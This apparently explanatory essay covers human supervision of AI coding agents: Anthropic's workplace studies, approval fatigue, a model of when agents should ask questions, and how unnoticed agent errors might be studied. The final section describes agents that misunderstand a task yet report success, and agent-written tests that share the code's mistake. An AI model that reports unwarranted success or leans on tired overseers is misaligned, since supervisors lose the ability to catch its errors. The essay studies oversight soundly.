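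An agent can prompt its supervisor to step in by asking a question. Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic warns against reading too much into this, because Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to ask necessary ones. Much of the study also relies on classifications that Claude produced, and the researchers could not check the underlying sessions by hand because of privacy rules.

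Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months, so they probably had less to correct. They may also have been checking less, as people often do when automation becomes more reliable.

### More output than anyone can read

Anthropic's employees later had far more agents to supervise. By August 2026, the agents they directed were working six hours for every hour the employees worked, according to Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, Wilmers and colleagues assumed a 40-hour week for each person. They then added up the running time of the agents and of any subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for itself,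 leaving out waits of more than 30 minutes.

A ratio of six to one therefore means about 240 agent hours a week for each person using agents, but it doesn't mean six times as much useful work. If an agent starts four subagents that search the same files for an hour, they add four hours to the total even if they find little.

Wilmers and colleagues estimate that reading everything these agents produce would take even non-technical employees half the working week.

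Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* and Diario TI both report that the agents spent about 80 percent of session time waiting for human input. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, instead attributes 80 percent of session delays to waiting for people. That would be a weaker claim, because it does not specify how much of a session consisted of delays.

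If the figure does refer to session time, Cummings and Mitchell's fan-out formula implies that one person can supervise only 1.25 agents (20/80 + 1) when each agent works for 20 minutes and waits for 80. Yet people at Anthropic run several. The formula counts waiting as a loss, which makes sense for a drone that burns fuel while it circles. An idle coding session may waste almost nothing, and a developer might leave one open all afternoon because she has more important work to do. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study does not discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business.

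Employees responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call meta-work, such as monitoring agents and building tools to show what the agents are doing. Business Today reports that meta-work rose from 10 percent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026. In an internal survey that April, 20 percent of employees said their work had shifted from doing tasks to managing Claudes, according to Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026). One engineer compared the job to looking after several children who all want attention equally. Hochstein sees the study as an example of an old idea in automation research, that new machines change the kind of work people do rather than reduce the amount.

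The study's closest measure of mistakes is a comparison of code written by people and by agents. Diario TI reports that several signs of later correction or deletion were no more common in the agents' code than in people's. This is mildly reassuring, but developers only correct mistakes they have found, so a low rate of correction could mean that the code is good or that people aren't checking it well. The researchers also accept that these signs don't capture every aspect of quality.

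In both studies, a company is also reporting on its own product. The second covers people who build that product, use it constantly and can ask its designers for help. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that such a company is not typical. Other offices may come to face the same overload as its employees, or the overload may be limited to a company that gives almost every task to agents.

### Approval fatigue

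When an agent asks for permission too often, users can stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which defeats the purpose of asking. This is called approval fatigue. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make it part of a larger argument that "oversight degrades the overseer".

Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's user has to get her own work done while also judging whether each of the agent's actions is safe. The agent interrupts her work to ask for these judgments, and gives her more material than she can review. Routine requests encourage quick, habitual answers, and people find it hard to switch to slow, careful thinking in the middle of a task. Because the agent does the work that would have kept her skills up, she becomes worse at judging its actions the longer she uses it. Mitchell and colleagues add that companies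 often train AI systems on people's feedback, so poor oversight could be reinforced in later agents.

Approval fatigue could explain the move to automatic approval in Anthropic's data, but so could growing trust or a reasonable decision that most requests are pointless. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to insert requests that users ought to refuse and see whether users refuse fewer of them as the total number of requests grows. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own reports as evidence of approval fatigue in coding.

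Older experiments only partly support the argument. In the two-hour drone study, students became less accurate at checking a computer's answers to the harder task, but they also relied on those answers less, so tiredness did not simply make them accept them. The advantage of consent in Ruff and colleagues' 2002 study, which a follow-up did not replicate, also suggests that requests for approval can sometimes keep people alert, perhaps when the requests are few and each is worth thinking about.

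The claim that skills fade is plausible for the reasons Bainbridge gave, but there is little direct evidence for it. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connectivity between parts of the brain. They call this initial evidence, and it concerns writing rather than supervision. To show that skill declines over months of supervising agents, a study would need to test the same people repeatedly and compare them with a group that kept doing the work by hand.

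As remedies, they recommend that developers of agents add friction at well-chosen points, so that people stop and think, and design displays that help users regain awareness. They also recommend that organisations using agents train people to recognise fatigue, rotate them, and help them keep their skills in the underlying work.

Friction makes sense only if it replaces other interruptions, since more requests would worsen the fatigue. In Anthropic's study, only 0.8 percent of actions on its public interface appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At 30 seconds per approval, a person would need more than eight hours to review 1,000 actions. If the agent asked only about the eight irreversible ones, she would need four minutes and have good reason to take each request seriously. This depends on identifying the irreversible actions correctly, and Claude classified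 them in the study with a limited view of the systems involved. Reversible mistakes can also do harm if nobody finds them until other work depends on them.

ParallelPilot is a partial test of the better displays. It made people feel more aware, but it did not measurably improve how well they thought they could redirect the agents. A display that takes a developer straight to the relevant code might do better.

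Of the measures organisations could take, manual practice has the best experimental support. In Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy's flight simulator, ten minutes of manual monitoring helped people detect more of the automation's later failures. Writing or debugging one part of a project by hand might similarly help a developer find faults in the rest, but the effect may not carry over from engine gauges to code. Training people to notice fatigue looks weaker. Urging people to be attentive did not improve performance on Mackworth's clock test, and recognising tiredness helps only if the person is free to stop. Rotating supervisors would let them stop, but each replacement would have to reconstruct several agents' work from logs that may be too long to read.

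### When an agent should ask a busy person

An agent could tire its supervisor less by finding more answers itself. But searching takes time and may fail, and a supervisor who knows the answer might have been free to give it. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, mathematically modeled the choice between searching and asking for several agents that share one supervisor.

In the model, each agent has one task and lacks one piece of information. For example, an agent buying equipment might not know the longest delivery time its manager will accept. In each period, the agent can search old records for the information or do work that doesn't depend on it, such as comparing prices. It can also send the manager a question and continue searching or working while it waits. If it finds the answer before the manager replies, it withdraws the question. The manager is available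 only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The aim is to minimise the combined burden of delay, searching, interrupting the manager and taking up her time with answers.

Each failed search makes the next one less promising, because the answer may not be in the records at all. Let p be the chance that it is there, and α the chance that a single search finds it if so. After k failures, the chance that the next search succeeds is

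q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / [1 − p + p(1 − α)^k]

If p is 60 percent and α is 50 percent, the first search has a 30 percent chance of success. After one failure the chance falls to 21 percent, after two to 14 percent and after three to 8 percent. Eventually another search isn't worth the effort.

Wang and colleagues show that an agent with plenty of other work can be better off asking a question sooner, even if the missing answer isn't holding it up yet. Suppose a search for the answer takes five minutes and the manager takes ten to reply. An agent with ten minutes of other work can ask at once, do that work while it waits and finish after ten minutes. If it searches first, it finishes after 15 minutes whether or not the search succeeds. An agent with no other work could finish in five minutes if its search succeeds, so it has more reason to search first. Agents with a lot to do may therefore send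 the person more questions, and send them earlier.

The manager also needs to know which question to answer first. Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking that scores each agent separately works in every case. To see why, suppose she can answer one question every ten minutes. Task A has stopped and loses 2 points for every ten minutes of delay. Tasks B and C would each lose 5 points for the same delay, but each has 20 minutes of other work left.

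If only A and B are waiting, she should answer A first, because B's agent can keep busy until she gets to it. The same is true of A and C. But if all three are waiting, answering A first means that either B's or C's agent runs out of work and finishes ten minutes late, which loses 5 points. Leaving A until last delays it by 20 minutes but loses only 4. A should therefore go first when only one of the others is waiting and last when both are, and no fixed score for A can produce both orders.

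Wang and colleagues solve this by calculating how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other and combining these figures. They tested this policy on 864 artificial cases with three or four tasks. On average, its costs were 0.07 percent above the lowest possible and 18 to 31 percent below those of three standard rules for when to ask. It also had the lowest average cost when agents built on language models carried out purchasing tasks.

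The model leaves out most of what makes supervision hard for people. Its manager always answers correctly, switches between agents' questions without extra effort, and never tires of them. The model can therefore be used to reduce the number of interruptions, but not to estimate how many would cause approval fatigue. The controller also has to know, or estimate, how likely each search is to succeed.

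In Crandall and colleagues' experiment, people scored no better when a computer chose which robot they dealt with next, which is another reason for caution. In an office too, showing the manager a recommended order and letting her depart from it would probably be better.

Even with a perfect search of old records, an agent would still need to ask the user many questions. In Anthropic's study, Claude stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops), and another 12 percent of stops were to request passwords or other access. Old records might settle some of the choices between approaches, but often the user won't have decided until the agent asks.

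### Mistakes that the agent does not report

Wang and colleagues' agents always identify what information they are missing. A real agent can misunderstand a request, finish the job and report success without showing any doubt. ParallelPilot's dashboard would mark that job as completed and prompt the developer to inspect the result, so finding the mistake would depend on how she responds.

Experienced developers seem to take shortcuts at this point. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which developers trusted an agent to follow its plan and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These habits are reasonable when time is short, but a developer who approved a good plan won't notice that the agent departed from it unless she looks, and a test catches only the errors its author thought to check for. If the agent also wrote the tests, they may contain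 the same misunderstanding as the code.

A direct experiment would give developers finished work from agents, with ordinary bugs whose number and location the researchers know. Some developers would supervise one agent and others four, either approving each action or stepping in only when something seemed wrong. The researchers would count both the bugs people found and the sound code they wrongly rejected. They could then use signal detection theory to test whether supervising more agents makes people worse at telling bugs from sound code or only more cautious.

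Such a study need not be large. If people catch 60 percent of bugs with one agent and 45 percent with four, researchers would need about 170 bugs in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, assuming each catch is independent. With 16 developers, as in the ParallelPilot trial, that is about eleven bugs per person in each condition. Some developers are better at finding bugs and some bugs are harder to find, so a careful study would use more people and sessions much longer than 20 minutes.
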